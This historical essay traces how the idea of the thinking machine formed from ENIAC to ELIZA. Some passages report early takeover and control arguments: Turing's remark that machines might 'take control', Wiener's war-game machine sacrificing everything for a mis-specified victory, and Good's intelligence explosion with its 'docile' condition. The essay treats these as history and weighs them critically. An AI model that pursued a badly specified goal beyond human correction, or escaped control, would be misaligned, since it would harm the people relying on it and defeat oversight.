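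Scientists had already blurred the distinction between computers and brains that Hartree was asking newspapers to respect, because they had borrowed words from biology. The technical release on ENIAC divided the machine's storage into "internal memory" and "external memory", then used "memory" as an ordinary technical term. In *Conjoined Twins*, the historian Thomas Haigh points out that the mathematician John von Neumann, in his 1945 design for the EDVAC, called the machine's parts "organs" and its logical switches "neurons". Von Neumann nevertheless avoided calling a computer a brain.

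### Edmund Berkeley's giant brains

Some insiders embraced the "giant brain" image, and AI researchers later also helped build the myth of the thinking machine. Edmund Berkeley was the most enthusiastic of the early insiders. A former insurance executive, he had spent ten months in Aiken's laboratory at Harvard during his naval service and was the most active member of the new Association for Computing Machinery. His *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949), which Haigh calls the first popular book on computer technology, described ENIAC and several other machines for general readers.

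Berkeley argued that nobody could yet observe how a brain thinks, so thinking could only be defined by behaviour. His examples of thinking were adding 12 and 8, reading a signpost at a fork in the road and choosing a direction, and looking up an address on a map. Machines could already add, choose between two courses according to the size of a number, and store and retrieve information, so he concluded that a machine can think.

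Berkeley's conclusion follows easily because he defines thinking so broadly. His first example of a machine doing the work of thought is an ordinary adding machine. He set a higher standard for a mechanical brain, which had to handle information, pass it automatically from one part to another and have flexible control over the order of its operations. Even that standard was easy to meet. Haigh notes that readers could follow Berkeley's instructions and build a thinking machine called Simon, which consisted of two light bulbs, some relays and two homemade paper-tape readers. Because Berkeley's claim covers a machine as simple as Simon, it is far weaker than the one a newspaper reader would take from the phrase "giant brain".

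Berkeley knew he was using figures of speech. In his preface he admitted that the machines "are not living", but defended writing about them as persons on the grounds that it made the subject vivid, just as people speak of "Old Man River". He said the crew of the Harvard machine often called it "Bessy, the Bessel engine", after a type of mathematical function. Mauchly, who had warned the press against exaggeration, was one of the experts who reviewed the technical chapters.

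Berkeley's book also connected the new machines with older fiction. Its last two chapters, on what thinking machines might do for people and how society might control them, quote from *Frankenstein* and *R.U.R.*, and Berkeley acknowledged his use of both works. In *We Have Never Been Digital*, Haigh argues that later talk of a computer revolution tended to follow the book's pattern. Berkeley predicted self-driving lawnmowers and machine translation, and asked what he would do when a robot "renders worthless all the skills I have spent years in developing".

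Berkeley had a commercial interest in the subject, since by 1949 he ran his own consulting firm. But he made his case openly, signing the book, explaining his reasoning and inviting readers to disagree. Herbert Simon, later a founder of artificial intelligence, first learned about computers from the book, and he assembled a mail-order kit that its sellers advertised as a "genuine brain machine". When Simon and others established the field in the mid-1950s, they reserved the word "thinking" for harder tasks such as proving theorems, learning and using language. Haigh describes this as a retreat from the idea that every digital computer was already thinking.

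### What the public believed

Martin concludes that there is "little doubt" that the press conference changed how people saw calculating machines. In one sense this must be true, because most people had never heard of an electronic computer before 1946. But this doesn't establish whether the headlines persuaded readers that the machine could think. Martin has no survey from 1946, and she acknowledges that researchers have found it difficult to assess how the press influences opinion. Joseph Klapper, one of the scholars she cites, held that people interpret what they read according to their own experience and the views of those around them, so the press contributes to their beliefs but is not the main cause.

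The earliest survey Martin cites is from 1963. Robert S. Lee analysed its results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970 and distinguished two popular views of the computer, as a beneficial tool and as an "awesome thinking machine". The second view included the claims that computers can think as a human being thinks, that there is no limit to what they can do, and that "electronic brain machines" are rather strange and frightening. Martin says a significant number of people still agreed with such statements in this survey and three later ones, the last from 1991, but she gives no percentages.

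Lee's survey is better evidence of what people thought than the headlines are, because Lee asked them. It shows that the public also held the image in the 1946 coverage seventeen years later, but not that the coverage put it there. By 1963 Americans had also read Berkeley and his successors and watched a UNIVAC forecast the 1952 presidential election on television, and some had seen computers arrive at work. One of the survey's statements also used the newspapers' phrase "electronic brain", which may have encouraged some people to agree. Agreement did not necessarily mean hostility, since a person could think a computer both awesome and useful.

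The statements Martin lists are mostly about intelligence, as the headlines were. A respondent who agreed that computers think like people might have meant only that they solve problems. None of the statements is about whether a computer has experiences or might rebel, although the one about strange and frightening machines shows that the survey's designers expected some unease.

### Computer makers and their worried customers

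Companies that sold computers had reasons both to encourage the "giant brain" image and to fight it. IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson, insisted that the Harvard Mark I calculator, unveiled in 1944, have a stainless steel case with blinking lights so that it would look futuristic. In 1953 W. B. Worthington, a business systems specialist, told his colleagues that the first firm in each industry to computerise would far outperform its rivals. Haigh notes that Worthington soon became a consultant, selling his expertise as a guide to the electronic future.

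The same promises frightened the people whose work the machines were supposed to do. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of Charles Yood, a doctoral student in history, who found cartoons, articles and press releases from the 1950s and 1960s in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss tells an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. The film comedy *Desk Set* (1957) drew on the same worry, and in it a computer dismisses a television network's whole research department and the head of the network.

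Yood thinks many small things caused the anxiety. For example, before buying a computer, firms sent in efficiency experts to look for tasks to automate, and workers concluded that their jobs were at risk. But he considers the "giant brain" image perhaps the biggest reason computers were slow to reach their potential. The business-machine industry eventually ran a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to persuade people that the electronic brain would not destroy their jobs.

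A 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study gave the industry some support. It covered 2,800 employees affected by the installation of large computers at 20 companies and found that only nine had lost their jobs. Yood warns that this number is a little misleading, since some firms moved people to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

Rozek (2014), in *As I See It*, a column for users of IBM computers, tells a more dramatic story in which IBM gave up research on artificial intelligence to reassure its customers. In this story, Nathaniel Rochester, chief engineer of the IBM 701, came back from the 1956 Dartmouth College conference that launched AI as a field and reported that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do. Customers became frightened and orders for the 701 dried up. IBM then announced that it was suspending its AI research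 and sent out its sales staff to say that computers can only do what people program them to do.

Rozek names no source for any of this, and some details are wrong. IBM had announced the 701's successor, the 704, in 1954, so a conference in 1956 can hardly have ended demand for the 701. Herbert Simon made the twenty-year forecast, and he published it in the 1960s. Other versions of the story put IBM's retreat around 1960 and usually cite *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI that Pamela McCorduck based largely on interviews. Interviews with participants are much better evidence than an unsourced column, but an internal report or instructions to the sales staff would be needed to establish why a company ended a programme, because memories recorded many years later can't.

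The retreat from AI research is therefore plausible but unproven. Yood's archival research is firmer evidence that computer makers wanted to calm the public, though the campaign he describes was about jobs. IBM stood to lose sales if office managers thought its machines would replace them, so it had reason to insist that computers were obedient tools.

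## Scientists' warnings and promises, 1948 to 1970

IBM wanted its customers to think of computers as obedient tools, but some prominent scientists were telling the public that machines might outgrow human control. Others promised machines that could do any job a person could, and a few did both. In 1948, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Cybernetics*, a best-selling book about control and communication in living things and machines. Over the next two decades, he and other experts publicly shared their hopes and fears about machines.

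### Turing on the BBC

The BBC often asked scientists to explain the new machines on the radio. In *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, Jones (2016) studied the surviving scripts from 1946 to 1956 and found that most of the mathematicians and engineers were reassuring. Douglas Hartree, who had complained to *The Times* about the phrase "electronic brain", told listeners that a computer carried out its instructions "literally and blindly".

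Speakers who studied animal brains were usually more willing to compare them with machines. In February 1948 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter described a mechanical tortoise he was about to build. He said it would moan pitifully in cold, damp weather and nestle against its owner's leg by the fire. The tortoises he built could steer towards a light and free themselves from obstacles, but none could do everything he had promised.

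In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing argued that a computer with enough storage and the right program can imitate any other calculating machine. He reasoned that it could also imitate a brain, if a brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated. He admitted that nobody knew how to write the program, but thought that by the end of the century it would probably be very hard to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's.

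Turing agreed with Hartree that a computer does only what people order it to do. But he said people do not necessarily know what their orders will lead to, just as someone can plant a seed without understanding how it germinates.

While discussing what he called irrational arguments against thinking machines, Turing said that many people opposed the idea simply because they disliked it, and that he could see why. A machine that could think, he said, might think better than people do. Even if people kept such machines in their place by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel humbled as a species. Turing thought that if machines ever surpassed people, they would almost certainly do so within a thousand years, and he called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He considered it a fair reason for anxiety, but not evidence that machines can't think.

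In about 1951, Turing gave a talk called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme made in Manchester for the BBC's Home Service. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He named the novel from which he borrowed this idea, Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

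Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant his remarks about a machine takeover. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, calls the passage "comic-strip stuff", while the philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads it as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Turing was certainly teasing somebody, because in the same talk he predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. But the takeover follows from his premises about speed and immortality, and he gave no reason why it would not happen.

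Few people probably heard the talk of 15 May, because it went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's intellectual network, which had about 1 percent of the radio audience in 1949, according to Jones. *The '51 Society* could have reached many more people because it was on the Home Service, which had 39 percent, but the number listening that day is unknown.

Wiener, who spoke on the Third Programme two weeks before Turing, had a more immediate worry. He expected an automatic machine to become cheaper than a single labourer, and warned of factories that would make a few people rich while their former workers had no jobs. Jones knows of no other speaker in these years who recognised that computers might cause social problems.

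### Wiener's argument about purposes

By the end of the decade Wiener was also warning about machines that do exactly what people tell them. He first made the argument in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, then published it in *Science* on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by attacking a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. He complained that people who believed this had dismissed Butler's warning that machines might take control.

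Wiener's first premise was that learning machines develop strategies their makers did not foresee. His example was checkers, for which IBM had a successful program. A simple game-playing machine gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces gained or their freedom to move, and chooses the move with the highest total. A learning machine also periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have best matched the wins, and continues playing with those. After 10 to 20 hours of this, he reported, such machines could beat their programmers. The programmer had written the rules for learning but could not predict the resulting tactics, or even the weights.

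The second premise was that a fast machine may finish before a person notices that something is wrong and can correct it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the nerves fail to report where the limbs are, so the patient falls over. Similarly, being able to stop a machine doesn't help someone who doesn't know when to stop it.

Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere with a machine once it has started, they must make sure beforehand that the goal they give it is "the purpose which we really desire" and not something that only resembles it.

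Wiener illustrated this with the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who uses magic to make a broom carry water while his master is away. The broom obeys, but the boy never told it how much water was enough, and he nearly drowns before the sorcerer comes back. Wiener pointed out that even if the counter-spell had been in the library, the boy might have drowned while looking for it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could ruin its owner in the same way, by filling his warehouses with unwanted bottles months before he realised he should have stopped.

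His most serious example was a machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. It could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to train it on war games, as armies train officers. Every war game needs a rule for deciding who has won, and the machine would learn whatever policy scored best under that rule. If the rule left out things the country cared about, the machine might sacrifice all of them, even the nation's survival, for "a nominal victory on points."

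This argument applies only when people hand a decision to a fast machine without keeping any way to check it. It does not require the machine to feel anything, want power or be cleverer than people in general. Wiener thought the human brain would remain superior at the higher levels of reasoning for a long time.

Wiener also made a weaker argument by comparing machines with slaves. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He concluded that Butler's catastrophe would come nearer as machines improved. This argument depends on a rebellious servant, unlike the earlier examples of the broom and the war game.

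Wiener, a professor of mathematics, openly relied on fiction, especially old tales about magic that grants wishes literally, to illustrate one of the most careful early warnings about automation. Besides Butler and the sorcerer's apprentice, he used a genie from the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

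### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, had been working since 1952 on the checkers program that best fitted Wiener's description. He replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, reusing Wiener's title and adding "A Refutation". Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are those of the programmer or follow from them by rules the programmer has set. He thought a program might one day change its own rules, or even design a better machine, but only after someone had instructed it how to proceed.

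Samuel agreed that people should give a machine the purpose they really want, and thought this was obvious. Anyone who wants the house at 70°F in the morning, he argued, should set the thermostat to 70, not 32. The owner can then sleep without fearing that the furnace will choose 32 instead.

Samuel was right to reject Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves. A human slave disobeys because of needs and wishes unrelated to the owner's orders, and Wiener gave no reason to think that a checkers program has needs or wishes. Samuel also had grounds to dispute Wiener's claim that designers lose an effective understanding of how a learning machine reaches its conclusions, because his own program weighed only a few dozen features and he could look up every weight.

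The rest of Samuel's reply misses Wiener's main argument. Samuel insisted that everything a machine does follows from its program and data, but the results can still surprise the person who wrote the instructions, as Turing had said on the radio. A machine can also do harm without a will, as the broom did. The thermostat is a poor comparison because its purpose is a single number that the owner can read off a dial, whereas nobody can write down everything a country wants from a war. Wiener and Samuel agreed that the purpose has to be right, but disagreed about how hard that is to achieve.

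Samuel made one exception, for machines built as large networks of artificial nerve cells. He conceded that these might behave unpredictably, and so be dangerous, because nobody would know their internal connections. He wrote that the largest networks of the time were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and that if practical ones ever arrived, people would have to study the question much more closely than he or Wiener had.

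Samuel's employer gained from the view that computers only do as they are told, but there is no sign that he held it for that reason. Two decades later, when he was at Stanford, Samuel (1981) still complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, in comments he wrote for a mathematician who had sent him Wiener's work. But he praised an essay from the early 1950s in which Wiener said that the danger came from human stupidity embodied in machines, not from any independent will. That is very close to the point of the war game, which suggests that Samuel objected mainly to the talk of slaves and Butler.

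### What readers of a news magazine learned

Few members of the public read *Science*, but on 24 February 1964 the weekly news magazine U.S. News & World Report printed *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with Wiener. The interviewer first asked whether computers would someday get the upper hand over people. Wiener said there was definitely such a danger "if we don't take a realistic attitude".

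He put most of the blame on laziness. People worshipped gadgets, he said, and were tempted to leave their decisions to "Tin Mike". Asked about thinking robots taking over the earth, he said this was science fiction unless people handed everything to the machine. If people proved less clever than their machines, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He did not expect machines to learn more than people for a long time, if ever, and thought only a tenth of computers were being used intelligently.

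Wiener's war game example appeared almost unchanged in the interview. He explained that soldiers learn from games, that a game needs a criterion for winning, and that a computer given the wrong criterion could "win the war technically and destroy everything". He answered "If we let them" when the interviewer asked whether machines could declare war and doom all mankind.

In the interview, Wiener mentioned that computers work rapidly but left out the *Science* article's point that they might act too fast for anyone to correct them. Readers learned that a computer could destroy everything by following a badly chosen goal, and that the remedy was to stop being lazy. The article's argument was less comforting, because even an alert, hard-working operator could be too slow.

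In an accompanying article, the magazine asked Robert Fano, who ran a large computing project at MIT, about halting computer technology. Fano said people could no more stop it than keep a river from the sea, though they could build dams to control the flow. He also compared computers to knives, which nobody would think of banning. The editors chose the alarming questions but let scientists answer at length, and neither man predicted a revolt.

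### Good's intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" in 1965. He had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and later advised the makers of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make".

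Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He did not explain how to make it docile. The condition also relies on the machine to supply the means of control, so people would have to trust its advice before they had any way of making it trustworthy.

The explosion also depends on each improvement making the next one possible without too much extra effort. If each step were much harder than the last, a machine could be better than people at designing machines and still improve only slowly. Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could improve on human designs, but not how far or how fast the process would go.

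Good opened his paper by declaring that the survival of humanity depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. His only warning was the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He remarked that people seldom made this point outside science fiction, and that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. Machines that design their successors had appeared in pulp magazines by 1932, in John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution". Turing may have influenced Good more than science fiction did, since the two had talked about machine intelligence during the war, and Turing had already predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people.

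### The promises of Simon and Minsky

The founders of artificial intelligence made much more definite forecasts. Two of the most confident were Herbert Simon, who worked with Allen Newell at what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and Marvin Minsky of MIT.

| Published | Who | What would happen | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Simon and Newell | A computer becomes world chess champion, proves an important new theorem and writes music | Within ten years |
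| 1960 | Simon | It becomes technically possible to replace people in "any and all human functions in organizations" | "Much less than 25 years" |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines can do "any work that a man can do" | Within twenty years |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating artificial intelligence is "substantially solved" | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Minsky, who disputed it | A machine has "the general intelligence of an average human being" | Three to eight years |

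Simon presented the first set of predictions to the Operations Research Society of America in November 1957, and the society's journal printed it early the next year. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, quotes its boldest sentence, "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman replied that such statements were magnificent but "not scientific writing". Simon and Newell defended the promise as a warning, saying they had a duty to alert the country's intellectual leaders to developments only a decade away. A computer beat the world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years later than predicted.

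Simon's 1960 forecast comes from an essay on whether machines would manage companies. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh quotes Simon's prediction that fewer people would be scientists and executives and more would be "mahouts and wheelbarrow pushers" (a mahout is an elephant driver). Simon was cheerful about automation, but his forecast might have worried office workers.

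People usually cite the twenty-year forecast from Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, so American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* presents it as a promise for 1985. Because Simon's book partly reprinted work from 1960, the twenty years may have started earlier. Minsky made his 1967 forecast in a textbook, *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines*.

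The 1970 forecast is less secure. On 20 November that year, *Life* magazine ran an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine able to read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The machine would then educate itself at fantastic speed, reach genius level within months, and have powers beyond calculation a few months later. The forecast added a timetable to Good's intelligence explosion and appeared in one of America's best-known magazines. Darrach added that other researchers thought the dates wishful and commonly said it would take fifteen years.

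Minsky later insisted that Darrach had misquoted him. Darrach stood to gain from a startling quotation and Minsky from disowning a failed prediction, so without a recording or notes, there is no good way to choose between their accounts. The textbook is better evidence of Minsky's optimism because he wrote it himself, but the period he gave there, "a generation", is much longer than eight years.

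Another remark attributed to Minsky shows how such lines change with repetition. In *Life*, Minsky says that once computers gain control, people who are lucky might survive as their pets. In the American Heritage version, which gives no source and seems to date the remark to 1967, computers within ten years "won't even keep us as pets".

Such promises were useful to a field that needed expensive computers and had little to sell. Garvey argues that Simon and Newell's forecasts persuaded the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) to pay for AI on an unprecedented scale. His source is a history of Cold War computing, not a document from the agency. Haigh agrees that AI's health depended on convincing sponsors that spectacular success was close. But he also says ARPA gave money to well-connected groups without competitive review, so personal contacts may have mattered more than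 anything Simon published. He calls the founders of AI "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their private obsessions.

Garvey also argues that the promises added to public fear of unemployment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics listed more than 800 publications on the effects of automation and related technology from 1956 to 1963, and in 1964 a group of public figures petitioned President Johnson about the danger to jobs. AI forecasts probably contributed to the fear, but factories and offices were installing automatic equipment anyway, and that would have worried people even without Simon's predictions.

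### Researchers and the myth of the thinking machine

Dianne Martin, who studied the headlines about ENIAC, blamed journalists for misleading the public about computers and credited computer scientists with trying to correct them. Natale and Ballatore (2017), in *Imagining the thinking machine*, tested this account against two magazines, *Scientific American* and the British *New Scientist*. Both magazines were aimed at scientists, engineers and other informed readers, and both published articles by AI researchers.

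The study covers 1950 to 1975. Natale and Ballatore took 1,240 articles on AI and related subjects from *Scientific American*'s index and found about 600 more by going through every issue of *New Scientist* from its launch in 1956. They closely read about 100 of the most relevant articles from each magazine and found three recurring patterns.

Writers on computers and robots borrowed words and ideas from other fields, especially biology and psychology. In *Scientific American* in 1950, Grey Walter suggested that engineers had unknowingly copied their own brains into their computers. In 1955 the mathematician John Kemeny wrote in the same magazine that he saw "no conclusive evidence for an essential gap between man and a machine". In 1971 *New Scientist* ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" above a report on a robot with a sense of touch.

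Writers also responded to failures by predicting future successes. In 1964 one contributor was sure that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities. A 1960 article suggested that AI might help cure cancer, on the grounds that cancer is an error in a control system. The computer scientist Donald Michie was more careful in 1972. He warned that no single technique would transform computer chess, but added that the consequences of a good way to represent chess knowledge "could be great".

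The third pattern was controversy. Critics appeared in both magazines during the most optimistic years, well before AI's funding troubles of the 1970s. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and Niagara Falls to power and cool it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such attacks helped sustain the idea of a thinking machine, because controversy attracts attention and gives both sides a reason to keep arguing. They compare AI with parapsychology, where believers and sceptics have been answering each other for generations.

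The study corrects Martin's view that scientists were only trying to restrain excitable reporters. Researchers such as Walter and Kemeny encouraged readers to see machines as brains, writing under their own names in magazines that other scientists read. Martin's account still holds for many of ENIAC's builders, who did protest in 1946, but not for the profession as a whole over the next twenty-five years.

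It is harder to say how much researchers exaggerated. Natale and Ballatore chose the most relevant articles and don't report how many fit each pattern, so their examples can't show how common exaggeration was or whether scientists exaggerated more than journalists. Their claim about controversy is the weakest, because they support it mainly by analogy with parapsychology and religion and don't measure whether criticism brought AI more attention. Some of their most striking examples, including the robot with real feeling and the cure for cancer, come from unsigned articles that journalists may well have written.

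## ELIZA and the debate over conscious machines, 1949 to 2021

People were arguing about whether a machine could feel long before *New Scientist* reported on the Japanese robot with "real feeling". A brain surgeon brought the argument into British newspapers in 1949.

### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the University of Manchester, gave a lecture called "The Mind of Mechanical Man" in London on 9 June 1949. He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto because of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by putting symbols together at random, and could know that it had written the work. Jefferson said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused. At most it could signal such feelings artificially, which he called "an easy contrivance".

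*The Times* reported Jefferson's lecture the next day under the headline "No Mind for Mechanical Man", and a day later printed a reply from Alan Turing, who worked at the same university. Turing said he didn't think anyone could rule out machines writing sonnets, though the comparison was perhaps a little unfair because "a sonnet written by a machine will be better appreciated by another machine". Jefferson later remembered this joke as a forecast. In a 1960 postscript, which Garrison, Morton and Norman quote in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, he wrote that Turing had been sure a machine would soon write a sonnet that another computer might enjoy.

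Jefferson had only denied that machines could have minds, but within a week others raised the fear of a takeover. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes a letter to *The Times* of 14 June in which a Catholic priest invoked Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* and urged scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's research. The *British Medical Journal* did the same in an editorial when it published Jefferson's lecture.

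He based his case on biology. He thought sex hormones caused much of animal behaviour, and imagined placing one of Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises beside a real one. He said a good demonstrator might fool credulous people into thinking the machine was a tortoise, but the real tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". According to *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the minutes of a seminar in Manchester that October, he admitted that the respiratory system was mechanical but would not say the same of the mind.

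In the philosophy journal *Mind*, Turing (1950) answered Jefferson and introduced the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. In its best-known form, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Turing called Jefferson's objection "the argument from consciousness". He replied that if the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be that machine, the same must be true of people. Nobody lives by that rule, and people instead adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

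He then imagined an oral examination on a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day", and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep answering this way.

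Turing's appeal to the polite convention that everyone thinks is a good answer to anyone who demands certainty about other minds. It is weaker against Jefferson, who had a reason to credit people but not machines with feelings, since people share his nerves and hormones. Turing extended the convention to anything that behaves in the right way, and Jefferson could reasonably have limited it to living things. Turing didn't claim that machines would have feelings, though. He acknowledged that consciousness was mysterious, but thought he could answer his question without solving the mystery.

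Turing and Jefferson argued again in January 1952 in a BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, the earliest known recording of a debate about artificial intelligence. Turing told a friend afterwards that Jefferson had been "rather disappointing".

The founders of AI took Turing's side, or at least adopted his method. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy liked his criterion because "no metaphysical notions of consciousness, ego and the like are involved". They also saw a weakness in it, since a machine might pass by looking up its replies in a suitable dictionary. ELIZA, a mid-1960s program, produced its replies in nearly this way.

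### How ELIZA worked

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA in *Communications of the ACM* in January 1966. A user typed a sentence on an electric typewriter connected to a large IBM computer, and the program typed a reply. The rules for its replies were in a separate script. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated psychotherapists of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can seem ignorant without seeming stupid. He later gave the example of a psychiatrist who asks a patient to describe the fishing fleet in San Francisco because he wants to hear what the patient will say about it.

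The program searched the sentence for keywords and used the highest-ranked one it found. It swapped some of the pronouns, turning "my" into "your" and "I" into "you". Next it tried the patterns listed under that keyword until one matched, and used it to divide the sentence into numbered pieces. It then put one or more of the pieces into a template and printed the result.

Suppose a user types "I think my neighbour hates the piano". In the published script "my" outranks "I", so "my" is the keyword. After the swaps the sentence reads "you think your neighbour hates the piano". The pattern matches any text, then "your", then any text, so the third piece is "neighbour hates the piano". One template is "Why do you say your" followed by the third piece, and the program prints "Why do you say your neighbour hates the piano". The next time the same pattern matches, the program uses a different template.

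If the user now complains "It's so loud", the program finds no keyword. It may reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on". It also stores some sentences containing "my", and may bring one back with "Earlier you said your neighbour hates the piano". A user could easily take this for interest. The program has no information about pianos or neighbours and does not analyse grammar, so an unusual sentence reveals its lack of understanding. When a tester recently typed "your foot itches", it printed "Why are you concerned over my foot itches".

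### The lost original

That tester was using Weizenbaum's own code, which nobody had seen for about fifty years. Jeff Shrager, a cognitive scientist, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout among Weizenbaum's papers in 2021. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of volunteers got it working. They typed in most of the roughly 2,600 lines by hand because text-recognition software couldn't read the faded print. They also wrote several missing functions and found a one-character error. On 21 December 2024 the program ran on a simulation of the original IBM machine. It reproduced the conversation Weizenbaum had published in 1966 almost exactly. There were two differences, because the printout lacks some features that the 1966 paper describes. The program also crashes when a user types a number.

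The restoration showed that Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA in MAD-SLIP, which combined a general-purpose language with his own tools for handling lists, and not in Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers, as was commonly believed. The mistake arose because Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the engineering firm BBN, read the 1966 paper and wrote a close imitation in Lisp. Cosell's version spread across the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which BBN helped to build. The computer that ran Weizenbaum's version was never connected to it. Most people who say they have talked to ELIZA have therefore used a copy, such as Cosell's or the short BASIC version that a hobbyist magazine printed in 1977 for owners of the first home computers to type in.

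Lane and colleagues also found a forgotten teaching mode, in which a user could type a plus sign to add or change rules in the middle of a conversation. Weizenbaum mentioned this mode in print only once, in passing, although it explains ELIZA's name, which comes from Eliza Doolittle, the flower-seller in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who learns to speak like a duchess.

### How people reacted

Weizenbaum's 1966 paper contains very little about users. He wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but did not say how many, who they were or what he had told them beforehand. He called this a "striking form of Turing's test" and asked what experiment would make it more rigorous. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) argues that Weizenbaum built the program for such experiments because he wanted to study how people find meaning in what a computer prints. The title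 of the 1966 paper and a signed outline in the archive support this reading, but Weizenbaum never ran the experiments.

In the best-known anecdote about ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, typed a few sentences to it and then asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum told this story in a 1967 article as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. He told it again in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), but by then he was alarmed that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

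In both of Weizenbaum's versions, his secretary knows that ELIZA is a program, and he doesn't report what she thought of it. Her request that he leave the room shows that she wanted privacy, which people also want when they write a diary. Later retellings often add that she believed the machine understood her.

A second story does involve someone who was fooled. Daniel Bobrow, who led AI research at BBN, reported in 1968 that one of the firm's executives had used a terminal running a copy of ELIZA, thinking that it connected him to Bobrow at home. The evasive replies annoyed the executive so much that he telephoned to complain. He had mistaken a program for a colleague, which is different from believing that a program can feel. None of these early reports describes anyone who thought ELIZA was conscious.

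A little evidence comes from outside Weizenbaum's circle. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital ran the program with their own script and complained that the conversations often led to arguments about whether the computer was intelligent, which distracted people from the study of communication. So at least some of their users were not convinced that it was intelligent.

### Automated therapy and Weizenbaum's objection

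Kenneth Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist who had advised Weizenbaum on his earlier programming tools, saw a medical use for such programs. In 1966 he and two colleagues described a similar program and suggested that hospitals short of therapists might use it. They estimated that one computer could treat several hundred patients an hour. They said the method needed more work before clinical use, and they did not claim that the computer would understand its patients.

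Weizenbaum was appalled, and asked in his 1976 book how a psychiatrist could see a parody of one interviewing technique and think it had captured anything of a human encounter. He was willing to suppose that computers might become very intelligent. But he thought their intelligence would come from a history unlike any human life, and that some work, such as a judge's or a therapist's, requires a person who has lived among other people and can respect them. He concluded that computers ought not to do such work even if they could.

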